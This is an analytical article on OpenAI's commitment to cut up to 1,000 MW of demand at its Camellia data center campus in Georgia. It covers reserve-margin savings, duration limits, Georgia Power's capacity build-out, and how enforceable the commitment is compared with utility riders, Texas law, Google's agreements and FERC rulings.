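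With enough batteries or generators, OpenAI would lose no computing, but it would have to buy 1,000 MW of equipment that it would need for curtailment only 100 hours a year. When cuts are rare, that favors using software to delay work, provided enough of it can wait. Batteries become more attractive if they also have other uses, such as providing backup power or smoothing the rapid swings in demand from large training runs.

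## What a gigawatt of curtailment is worth to Georgia's grid

If Camellia can always cut its demand by 1,000 MW at the peak, Georgia Power could need about 1,250 MW less generating capacity. The saving is larger than the cut because the utility also keeps reserve capacity on top of the load it must serve. The 1,250 MW figure is close to the maximum, and limits on the length, number or timing of cuts would reduce the saving.

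### The reserve-margin calculation

Planners estimate the capacity that a new customer requires with a short formula:

Capacity needed = firm load × (1 + reserve margin)

With a 25% reserve margin, serving all 3,200 MW of Camellia's demand as firm load requires 4,000 MW of capacity. If Georgia Power can count on cutting 1,000 MW at the peak, only 2,200 MW is firm, which requires 2,750 MW of capacity. The 1,250 MW difference is the 1,000 MW of curtailed load plus the 250 MW of reserves that load would have required.

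Georgia Power's actual reserve margin is close to 25%. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) testified for the PSC's staff on the utility's request for new capacity. Their *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* reproduces Georgia Power's forecast for 2031, in which a winter peak of 25,065 MW requires 31,365 MW of capacity, 25.1% more than the peak. Staff preferred a target of 24.5% instead of 26% for the Southern system. The lower target works out to about 23.7% on Georgia Power's own peak.

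| Reserve margin | All 3,200 MW firm | 2,200 MW firm | Capacity saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power, winter (25.1%) | 4,004 MW | 2,753 MW | 1,251 MW |
| PSC staff, winter (23.7%) | 3,957 MW | 2,720 MW | 1,237 MW |
| Georgia Power, summer (19.1%) | 3,811 MW | 2,620 MW | 1,191 MW |

The choice of margin hardly affects the result, but a single margin may not suit every kind of customer. Georgia Power holds reserves partly because homes use far more power in a harsh winter, while a data center uses about the same amount in any weather. Staff gave this steady demand in cold weather as one reason for their lower target. A data center still needs reserves against power plant breakdowns, but perhaps not the full 25%. If Camellia needed only 15%, cutting 1,000 MW would save 1,150 MW.

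The 2025 settlement before the Georgia Public Service Commission left this question open. Georgia Power will collect data on how its large customers use power, and it must meet with the commission's staff before 30 June 2027 to discuss how to model data centers in its reserve study.

### When a cut counts for less than its size

The formula assumes that the full 1,000 MW will be available for as long as Georgia Power needs it. Planners don't usually give a time-limited resource that much credit. Batteries are the closest comparison, since they also run out after a few hours. Newsome and colleagues, following Georgia Power's own assumptions, credit a 500 MW battery at Plant Wansley with its full capacity in winter, but credit the 250 MW batteries at McIntosh and South Hall with only 200 MW each. The discount probably reflects how little each additional battery helps once a system has many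 of them, although transmission limits can also lower a resource's rating.

If Georgia Power listed Camellia's commitment as a resource and gave it the same 80% credit, it would count for 800 MW, about 450 MW less than the formula gives. The 20% discount accounts for 200 MW of the gap. The other 250 MW is an accounting difference, because subtracting the curtailment from firm load also removes the reserves held against that load, while listing it as a resource does not.

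To illustrate the effect of a limit on duration, suppose demand on a winter morning peaks between 7 and 8 a.m. In the three hours before, demand is 900, 600 and then 200 MW below the peak. In the three hours after, it is 100, 500 and then 900 MW below. To lower the morning's highest demand by 1,000 MW, the campus would have to cut back for all seven hours, though it would need to shed the full gigawatt only between 7 and 8.

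With a four-hour limit, Georgia Power would do best to use the cut from 6 to 10 a.m. Demand would then be highest from 5 to 6 a.m., at only 600 MW below the original peak.

| Longest cut allowed | Reduction in the morning's peak | Capacity saved at a 25.1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1,000 MW | 1,251 MW |
| 4 hours | 600 MW | 751 MW |
| 3 hours | 500 MW | 626 MW |
| 2 hours | 200 MW | 250 MW |

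A yearly limit could reduce the commitment's value just as much. If the contract allowed twenty hours a year and a hard winter brought four mornings like this one, Georgia Power would run out of hours on the third. It would need other capacity for the fourth morning, and that capacity would also be available on the first three. The commitment would still have some value, because the utility's model averages the risk of shortages over many simulated years, most of which are milder.

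A long notice period would use up the allowance faster, because Georgia Power would have to call for cuts based on forecasts, some of which would be wrong. If half the calls were unnecessary, a forty-hour allowance would provide twenty useful hours.

### The hours needed in a real emergency

The Tennessee Valley Authority's outages during Winter Storm Elliott suggest how long a data center might have to cut its power use. On 23 December 2022, customer outages ended about six and a half hours after TVA declared its highest emergency level. The next morning's outages lasted nearly six hours, by TVA's account. A data center that cut back throughout both periods would have done so for about twelve hours, or 0.14% of the year.

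Even a twenty-hour yearly allowance would have covered that, but not if each cut were limited to four hours. If TVA had used the four hours as soon as it declared the emergency on the 23rd, the cut would have ended just before it began disconnecting customers. TVA could have waited, but it would have risked its neighbors' emergency power running out.

### What Georgia Power is already building

The commitment came too late to affect the largest expansion under way. On 19 December 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission unanimously approved all 26 resources that Georgia Power had requested, totaling 9,886 MW (*Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*).

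| Resource | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Five new combined-cycle gas units at Plants Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh | 3,692 MW |
| Contracts with existing gas plants | 2,125 MW |
| Batteries, owned or under contract | 3,669 MW |
| New solar plants with batteries | 350 MW |
| Purchase from Mississippi Power | 50 MW |

The projects Georgia Power will own would cost at least $16 billion to build, AJC reported, citing the company's filing with federal securities regulators. Newsome and colleagues used a figure of $20 billion and estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the life of the assets. Their estimate leaves out the major transmission lines needed to serve new large customers.

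Georgia Power expected to be 8,865 MW short of capacity in 2031. Staff put the shortage at 2,786 MW, counting only data centers with signed contracts and using their own margin. The estimates differ by 6,079 MW, nearly five times the most that Camellia's curtailment could save, so the forecast depends far more on how many data centers arrive than on whether one of them can cut back.

New contracts have since made staff's lower estimate out of date. OpenAI's contract alone would eventually add almost 4,000 MW to that estimate, or about 2,700 MW if Georgia Power could rely on the full curtailment.

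### Building less or serving more

FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* repeats the claim that curtailment reduces the need for new generation. This is true if demand is fixed. But Georgia Power could use the same 1,251 MW to serve another 1,000 MW data center, and then it would build just as much generation as before.

This second outcome looks more likely in the next few years. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026) says about 80% of the approved capacity, or roughly 7,900 MW, will serve new large customers. Camellia would take about half of that if all its load were firm, and about 35% with curtailment. Southern says customers have already claimed all the new capacity, which leaves few other uses for the capacity that curtailment would free.

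Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists potential projects totaling 76,200 MW through the mid-2030s. Many will never be built, and developers often shop the same project to several utilities, but even a small fraction of that total would absorb the capacity Camellia frees. Other customers could still benefit if the additional data centers paid more than they cost to serve.

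Georgia Power's next round of purchases is the first real chance to build less. Georgia Power (2026) asked the PSC in April for permission to seek 2,000 to 6,000 MW of dispatchable capacity, which it can turn on when needed, for 2032 and 2033. OpenAI expects the campus to receive its last phase of power in 2032, so the timing fits. A saving of 1,251 MW would be about a fifth of the high end of that range and more than 60% of the low end. Georgia Power made the request three months before announcing the OpenAI deal, and the range is so wide that nobody outside the company can tell whether the company had already assumed some curtailment.

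The incoming commissioners may press the company on this. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the PSC's new Democratic majority is targeting the utility's gas expansion.

### The gas units at Plant McIntosh

One of the new gas plants, McIntosh Unit 12, will be in the same county as Camellia. The December order certified the 757 MW combined-cycle unit, due in November 2030, along with the 250 MW battery. A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat from its gas turbine to make more electricity, which makes it efficient enough to run for much of the year.

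The Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* describes an August 2026 hearing on a proposal that could add two combined-cycle units to the plant. The order covers only one, so a second would need its own certificate from the PSC.

Georgia Power counts Unit 12 as 797 MW in cold weather, when gas turbines produce more. Camellia's curtailment, credited at 80%, would provide about the same winter capacity, 800 MW. It could not replace the unit's energy, because a hundred hours of full curtailment would save 0.1 million MWh, while Unit 12 would generate about 4 million MWh a year running at an average of 60% of its capacity.

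At full power, Camellia would use 28 million MWh a year, equal to a sixth of all the energy Georgia Power expected to need in 2031. Even if curtailment worked perfectly at the peak, the utility would have to produce or buy nearly all of that energy. Curtailment can better replace plants and batteries that the utility would keep mainly for cold mornings and hot afternoons.

The commitment has one advantage over a power plant. If OpenAI left, Georgia Power would lose the 1,000 MW of curtailment along with the 3,200 MW of demand, but a plant built for the campus would still have to be paid for. According to staff's testimony, Unit 12 has a life of 45 years, while OpenAI's contract lasts 25.

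### What the saving might be worth in dollars

Neither company has put a price on the commitment, but staff's testimony can be used to set a rough ceiling on its value. Newsome and colleagues estimated that the full package of new resources would add $3.4 billion a year to the revenue Georgia Power needs by 2031, an average of about $344,000 a year per megawatt.

At that rate, avoiding 1,251 MW would save about $430 million a year, and avoiding 800 MW about $275 million. If the savings were spread evenly over all the energy Georgia Power expected to supply in 2031, a home using 1,000 kWh a month would save about $2.60 a month in the first case and $1.70 in the second.

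Both figures are probably too high. The average includes combined-cycle units, which cost more to build than the simple turbines a utility would normally choose for a few hours of use a year. Any credit OpenAI receives for curtailment would also reduce the savings. Still, a benefit of even $100 million a year would be worth having. It would be separate from the $950 million a year that Georgia Power attributes to revenue from large customers, unless the utility has already included it in its cost forecasts.

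### Whether any forecast counts the 1,000 MW

The utility can build less only if its planners either subtract the 1,000 MW from the load they expect to serve or list it among their resources. Public searches through early December 2026 found no filing in which Georgia Power does either.

Georgia Power's first-quarter report on large loads, filed in May, lists 12,400 MW of commitments from 31 customers. A footnote adds that commitments for another 3,200 MW came in April. Georgia Power did not name the customer or customers, but the amount matches Camellia. The public version counts all 3,200 MW and does not list curtailable load separately. This is weak evidence about Georgia Power's planning, since the report is meant to track demand and came out before OpenAI signed its contract.

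Georgia Power may also have no settled way of counting a curtailment commitment. *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026) describes this one as the first flexibility provision in a Southern contract with a data center customer. Georgia Power's next long-range plan, due in 2028, should show how the utility treats the commitment, because the plan must set out the expected peak and the resources available to meet it.

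The PSC heard testimony about flexible loads when it considered the 9,886 MW. Testifying for the PSC staff, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) said in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* that flexible loads might further reduce the company's forecast. Lucy Metz, a witness for the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, argued that flexibility could help minimize the cost of serving large customers.

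The commissioners responded by ordering the flexibility report that the December 2025 settlement called for. It was due in April 2026 but does not appear in public searches. Georgia Power may have filed it unnoticed or as a trade secret. The report should show whether other data centers would accept terms like OpenAI's. If several did, their combined curtailment would be worth less per megawatt than Camellia's alone. In the hypothetical morning above, lowering the peak by 2,000 MW would take longer cuts than lowering it by 1,000 MW, because demand would otherwise exceed the lower limit for more of the day.

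### The Duke study and its limits

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta, Patino-Echeverri and Cowie-Haskell, makes the best-known argument for flexible data centers. It estimates how much new demand existing power systems could serve without added capacity if that demand could drop briefly when the grid is busiest.

They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that together cover about 95% of the national peak. To every hour they added the same amount of new load. Whenever the total rose above the highest seasonal peak that the system had already served, they cut the new load by the excess:

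Cut = existing demand + new load − past seasonal peak (or zero, if the result is negative)

They then raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used in a year. The country could add 76 GW with cuts of 0.25%, and 98 GW with cuts of 0.5%, including about 8 GW in Southern Company's area. For 8 GW of load, 0.5% is about 350,000 MWh a year, the same as shutting it down completely for 44 hours.

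Camellia only partly fits this calculation. In an hour when existing demand matches the past peak, the formula requires the new load to fall to zero. OpenAI has agreed to shed at most 1,000 MW, so the other 2,200 MW would need new capacity. Southern has also contracted for 17 GW of large loads, according to Lutz, which is more than twice the room that Duke found. Most of that load is presumably firm, since OpenAI's flexibility clause was the first of its kind.

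The method also looks only at demand and assumes that the power plants that met the old peak will be running whenever demand gets that high again. That assumption is risky in the Southeast, where TVA's plants failed during Elliott just as demand climbed. Adding load at all hours also keeps the system near its limit for more of the year, so a plant failure is more likely to cause a shortage.

Later studies have tried to make the estimates more realistic. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) uses a national model that simulates power plants, storage, large loads and transmission between regions together, hour by hour. It criticizes earlier work for assuming that data centers will go where the grid has room, when companies also choose sites for land, water, fiber connections, workers and how soon they can get power. Even with its more detailed model, the paper treats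 its estimates as upper bounds. One of the limits in its title, the depth of the cut, is the constraint that matters most at Camellia.

According to *Shift or curtail?* (2026), the value of a data center's flexibility depends on its grid. Georgia's grid will soon have several thousand megawatts of new batteries. Those with four hours of storage can cover the sharpest part of a winter peak but not a whole freezing night. A four-hour cut at Camellia would largely duplicate these batteries, but a cut that could last ten hours would help cover the hours they can't.

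### Why the lines must still carry the full load

Curtailment saves less on transmission than on generation. Georgia Power needs enough power plants to meet the whole system's peak, but the lines into the campus must carry the campus's own peak load. On a mild night in April, Georgia Power might have thousands of megawatts of idle plants while Camellia ran at its full 3,210 MW. The lines would therefore have to be built for 3,210 MW even if Camellia cut its load to 2,210 MW on a January morning.

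Georgia is building a great deal of transmission in any case. Georgia Power's *2025 IRP* overview lists 1,000 miles of new lines over ten years to serve growth of all kinds. The Statesboro Herald reports transmission and natural gas projects in Effingham County to meet data center demand. OpenAI has promised to pay for the infrastructure that serves its campus.

A cut at Camellia could save more on transmission lines farther from the site. The lines that carry power across the state are often busiest when total demand is highest, so using 1,000 MW less at Camellia might relieve some of them and delay an upgrade. The benefit would depend on where the power was coming from at the time. A cut near the coast would do little for an overloaded line in north Georgia.

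Curtailment could even let Georgia Power build one fewer line to the campus, if the utility could use it when equipment failed. Utilities generally build enough lines that losing any one does not overload the rest. Suppose each line to Camellia could carry 1,100 MW. Three lines could supply a 3,200 MW load, but if one failed, the other two could carry only 2,200 MW, so the utility would build a fourth. If the campus could shed 1,000 MW before the remaining lines overheated, three might be enough.

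The cut would have to happen within minutes, at any time of year, and would probably have to be automatic. It would also have to last until crews repaired the line, which could take days. Georgia Power mentions both grid stability and periods of high demand in describing the agreement, but neither company has said whether a failed line would be grounds for a cut.

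## How binding the commitment is, judged against published curtailment rules

Georgia Power can safely rely on Camellia's curtailment instead of building a power plant only if it is confident that the campus will cut its power use when told to. That confidence has to come from the contract or from equipment that lets the utility make the cut itself. The contract is secret, but Georgia Power publishes its terms for buying curtailment from other businesses, and Texas has a law on curtailing large data centers. Both give a sense of what a binding commitment looks like.

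### What an enforceable clause contains

With invented numbers, a complete clause for Camellia might let Georgia Power require the campus to hold its demand at or below 2,210 MW, on 30 minutes' notice, when the utility expects its reserves to fall below a set level. Georgia Power could do so for up to eight hours at a time and 100 hours a year. OpenAI would have to prove once a year that the campus can comply, and would pay a fixed sum for every megawatt above the limit during a curtailment. If the campus had not responded by ten minutes after the deadline, Georgia Power could disconnect part of it.

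Without a defined trigger, the two companies could spend the first hour of an emergency arguing about whether it qualifies. The notice period and the yearly limit protect OpenAI, and planners also need them to calculate how much capacity the curtailment can replace. A yearly test would expose faulty control software before a winter emergency. The penalty gives OpenAI a reason to comply when its computers are busy, and the right to disconnect covers cases where OpenAI can't or won't comply.

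### The baseline problem

The 2,210 MW limit in this example caps the campus's total draw, which a meter can measure. A contract could instead require a cut of 1,000 MW from a baseline, which is an estimate of what the campus would have drawn without the call and can't be metered.

Suppose the contract uses the campus's full contracted load of 3,210 MW as the baseline, whatever the campus was really using.

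| Demand before the call | Demand during the call | Real cut | Cut measured from 3,210 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,210 MW | 2,210 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 2,700 MW | 2,210 MW | 490 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 2,210 MW | 2,210 MW | None | 1,000 MW |

In the last row, OpenAI appears to deliver the full gigawatt without switching anything off. This could happen if chips arrived late or a building was closed for an upgrade.

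The harm from this depends on what Georgia Power was counting on. If its planners set aside capacity for 2,210 MW, the campus is using no more than they expected. But an operator who sees the campus drawing 2,700 MW and counts on a 1,000 MW drop will be 510 MW short. Georgia Power would also overpay if it credited OpenAI for 1,000 MW and usually got half of that.

A ceiling designed for the finished campus would not limit demand while the campus was still small. If the power arrived in five equal yearly steps from 2028, demand would not pass 2,210 MW until 2031, so OpenAI would not have to reduce its use for the first three years. The contract would need a lower ceiling for each phase.

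A baseline drawn from recent use has a different weakness, because a customer that expects a call can raise its demand beforehand and then take credit for lowering it. An AI campus could do this more easily than most factories, by starting jobs ahead of schedule. But because a data center's demand is steady, a reading taken just before the utility gives notice should be a fairly good baseline.

### Georgia Power's published terms

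Georgia Power's *Curtailable Load* (2025), a rider that businesses can add to their ordinary electricity rate, contains nearly all the parts of the invented clause. A business must offer to cut at least 200 kilowatts. Georgia Power can call for the cut during "periods of extreme supply and demand conditions," with at least 30 minutes' notice, and the customer's metered demand must then stay below an agreed "firm demand level." Each customer's agreement sets the maximum length of a single cut and the maximum total hours of cuts per year.

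To deal with the baseline problem, Georgia Power estimates the customer's typical demand over a year and pays only for the difference between that estimate and the firm level. It updates the estimate annually, so a business that starts using less power will soon earn less for curtailment. Customers must also demonstrate a cut in demand every year unless they fully complied with a real curtailment call in the most recent calendar year.

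In return, the customer gets a monthly credit worth 75% of the capacity value of its cut, adjusted for the number of hours it offers. If a megawatt of capacity were worth $100,000 a year, and Camellia's 1,000 MW earned full credit, OpenAI would receive $75 million a year on these terms. Georgia Power's system would save the remaining $25 million.

A customer that fails to cut back may have to pay a "compliance incentive" based on the value Georgia Power lost. The utility may also end the arrangement, stop the credits and reclaim any past credits that exceeded the value it received. It may add a charge for the forecast cost of replacement capacity over the next 60 months. At $100,000 per megawatt per year, that would come to $500 million for a commitment the size of Camellia's. But under the rider, Georgia Power "may" impose these charges and doesn't have to, so enforcement depends partly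 on how willing it is to penalize a large customer.

The agreements run for six years and renew every January for another six. A customer that wants to leave must say so by 30 June and serve out the rest of its term, which gives Georgia Power about five and a half years to find other capacity.

Georgia Power's newer rider, *Large Customer Owned Resiliency* (2025), matches Camellia more closely than *Curtailable Load*, which excludes customers on the Time of Use – Supplier Choice rate. The newer rider admits those customers if they expect to need at least 100 MW and have a minimum bill, as the large-load customers covered by Georgia's 2025 rules do. Participants reduce their demand on the grid by running their own on-site equipment, which must have a firm fuel supply. Depending on the customer's agreement, Georgia Power can call on that equipment for a system-wide shortage, a local constraint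 or another purpose.

This rider also has a stronger remedy, because if a customer doesn't comply, Georgia Power may temporarily interrupt that customer's service to get the promised reduction. However, the rider sets no yearly test and leaves the detailed penalties to each customer's agreement.

Both riders are voluntary. Georgia Power's *Real Time Pricing* (2023) mentions a third voluntary option, which lets businesses that pay hourly prices choose to be interruptible under a separate credit rider. Nothing public shows that OpenAI's contract uses any of the three. The riders show that Georgia Power can publish its notice period, its payment formula and the consequences of failing to curtail without revealing a customer's business plans.

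### How large a penalty would have to be

The power a data center gives up may be worth far less than the computing it loses. Suppose a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion a year. A four-hour cut would then lose about $4.6 million, and twenty-five such cuts about $114 million. A company concerned only with money would give up a $75 million credit rather than make all twenty-five cuts, but it would not risk a $500 million termination fee.

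The example probably overstates OpenAI's temptation to ignore a call, because the company could delay its least valuable work first and would get bad publicity if homes lost power while its campus kept running. Still, a penalty based only on the utility's losses, like the rider's ordinary penalty, could be too small to influence an AI company.

### Texas makes some curtailment compulsory

Texas took a different approach in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It applies to customers of 75 MW or more, and its main curtailment requirement covers those that connect after 31 December 2025. Before such a customer connects, its utility must have a procedure, and any equipment needed, for cutting the customer's power when ERCOT, the state's grid operator, orders outages. The law exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. It offers no payment for these cuts, so the customer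 gets its grid connection in return.

This makes a promised cut much easier to enforce, since the utility doesn't have to rely on the customer's software or goodwill. But the requirement takes effect late in an emergency, when ERCOT is already ordering outages. OpenAI has promised to reduce Camellia's demand before households are affected.

Another part of the law can take effect earlier. During a grid emergency, once ERCOT has used most of the reserves it buys on the market, it can have large customers with substantial backup generation run their generators or reduce their demand.

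The law also creates a voluntary service in which large customers compete to sell demand reductions to ERCOT ahead of an expected emergency. Participants must get at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when prices rise, or that sell ERCOT another reliability service, cannot take part. This rule addresses a version of the baseline problem, because a site that would have shut down anyway when prices rose provides no additional reduction.

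The statute leaves many details to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, but it specifies who must curtail and in what kind of emergency. Georgians cannot find out as much about Camellia's commitment.

### Google's agreements with utilities

Google's commitments are voluntary contracts, so they resemble OpenAI's more closely. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and TVA to reduce the power used by machine learning at its data centers. In an earlier trial with the Omaha Public Power District, it cut back during three grid events in 2024.

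The TVA agreement is the nearest parallel to Camellia. TVA also plans its own system and has no capacity market, so it too had to negotiate terms directly with its customer, Google. Google said flexibility could help data centers connect sooner and reduce the need for new power plants and transmission lines, but cautioned that only some locations could offer it because services such as Search and Maps have to stay available.

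Google's announcement did not give a price, a notice period or a penalty, so it is little help in judging whether OpenAI accepted strict or lenient terms. Google has a record of cutting its power use at a utility's request, though by much less than a gigawatt.

### Federal and regional rules

No federal rule requires Camellia to curtail. In October 2025, the Department of Energy proposed national procedures for connecting large loads. They would apply to customers above 20 MW, according to the National Law Review. Those customers could choose to be curtailable in exchange for a faster, 60-day connection study, according to the Compute Law Blog.

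FERC took a narrower approach in June 2026, ordering regional grid operators to "either defend or revise their tariffs" for large customers. Latitude Media reports that grid operators must accommodate these customers either by letting them locate beside power plants or through curtailment at peak times. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FERC chairman preferred these orders to a national rule largely because they were quicker. The orders do not cover utilities such as Georgia Power, which are outside the regions run by grid operators.

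FERC told PJM to create new transmission services for data centers located beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that one of these lets a data center connect before the necessary grid upgrades are finished, provided it accepts interruptions until then. FERC settled some of the rates and terms in June 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). The early-connection service is voluntary and temporary, whereas Camellia's agreement runs for 25 years.

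PJM then tried to make curtailment compulsory for large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October 2026. It found that the curtailment proposal intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), concludes that the ruling left the issue largely to the states.

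The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on load flexibility, customers supplying their own capacity and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

For Georgia, the October ruling matters more than the new proposals. If curtailing data centers is mainly a state matter, the Georgia PSC is best placed to set a standard for future contracts, such as a yearly test or a minimum penalty. The Senate permitting bill would remove any doubt about that power.

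### Camellia beside the published terms

The table compares Camellia with Georgia Power's two riders, the compulsory cuts in Texas, and Google's contracts. "Unknown" means neither OpenAI nor Georgia Power has made the term public.

| | Camellia | Curtailable Load rider | Customer Owned Resiliency rider | Texas, new loads of 75 MW or more | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Negotiated contract | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary contracts |
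| Trigger | "Certain times"; exact trigger unknown | Extreme supply and demand conditions | The same, including local constraints | ERCOT orders outages | Not in its announcement |
| Who makes the cut | Unclear | Customer | Customer, or utility if the customer fails | Utility | Google |
| Notice | Unknown | At least 30 minutes | Usually at least 30 minutes | Not set in the statute | Not in its announcement |
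| Limits on hours | Unknown | In each agreement | In each agreement | Not set in the statute | Not in its announcement |
| Baseline or ceiling | Unknown | Agreed ceiling; typical demand updated yearly | Agreed ceiling | Not needed if the utility cuts supply | Not in its announcement |
| Test | Unknown | Yearly, unless a real call serves | None in the rider | Not set in the statute | Not in its announcement |
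| Remedy for failure | Unknown | Charges, loss of credits, termination fee | Charges and temporary interruption | Utility can cut the supply | Not in its announcement |
| What the customer gets | Unknown | Credit at 75% of capacity value | Credit at 75% of capacity value | Connection to the grid | Possibly faster connection |

The blanks in Camellia's column show what is not publicly known, and the contract may well specify every missing term. Georgia Power would have had to depart from its own standard practice to sign a gigawatt agreement with no test or penalty, and PSC staff could have asked about such an omission. But a contract this large gives OpenAI more bargaining power than an ordinary business, so it may not have accepted the standard terms.

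### Whether it is among the largest

Georgia Power's claim about the commitment's size holds up against the best-known comparisons. Google has also contracted to curtail a gigawatt, but across five utilities. The bitcoin mining company Riot Platforms has already switched off machines at its Rockdale, Texas, site many times when power was expensive, and it has earned credits from ERCOT for demand response. But the site's capacity is about 700 MW, so even a complete shutdown would free up less power than a full cut at Camellia.

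If a 1,500 MW data center connected in Texas under the new law, its utility would need to be able to curtail it during ordered outages, and the cut could exceed Camellia's 1,000 MW. This would not contradict Georgia Power's claim, because the curtailment would be a legal obligation rather than a commitment the company had offered.

### What "up to" and "the ability to reduce" tell us

The phrase "up to 1,000 MW" doesn't establish that the commitment is weak. It could describe a strict contract with a ceiling of 2,210 MW, or a clause under which OpenAI offered whatever it could spare on a given day.

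The companies' statements most naturally mean that Georgia Power has a contractual right to a reduction, at least under certain conditions. The stronger evidence is Georgia Power's stated "ability to reduce" delivery, since a company would not normally describe a purely voluntary pledge that way. OpenAI also calls flexibility "a resource that utilities can call on," which suggests that the utility decides when to use it.

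That right might come with a switch that disconnects buildings from the grid. If Camellia's six buildings used equal amounts of power, each would draw about 535 MW, and disconnecting two would cut demand by about 1,070 MW. Those two buildings would have to run on batteries and generators or stop computing, and the sudden drop in demand could disturb the voltage nearby. Georgia Power would do better to let OpenAI's software make the cut in an orderly way and keep disconnection as a last resort.

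If Georgia Power has only a right to request a cut, its remedy after a failed cut is probably money. A large enough payment could pay for replacement capacity for later winters, provided the PSC made sure that customers received the benefit. But on the morning of the failed cut, the utility would still be up to 1,000 MW short and might have to disconnect the homes that OpenAI had promised to protect.
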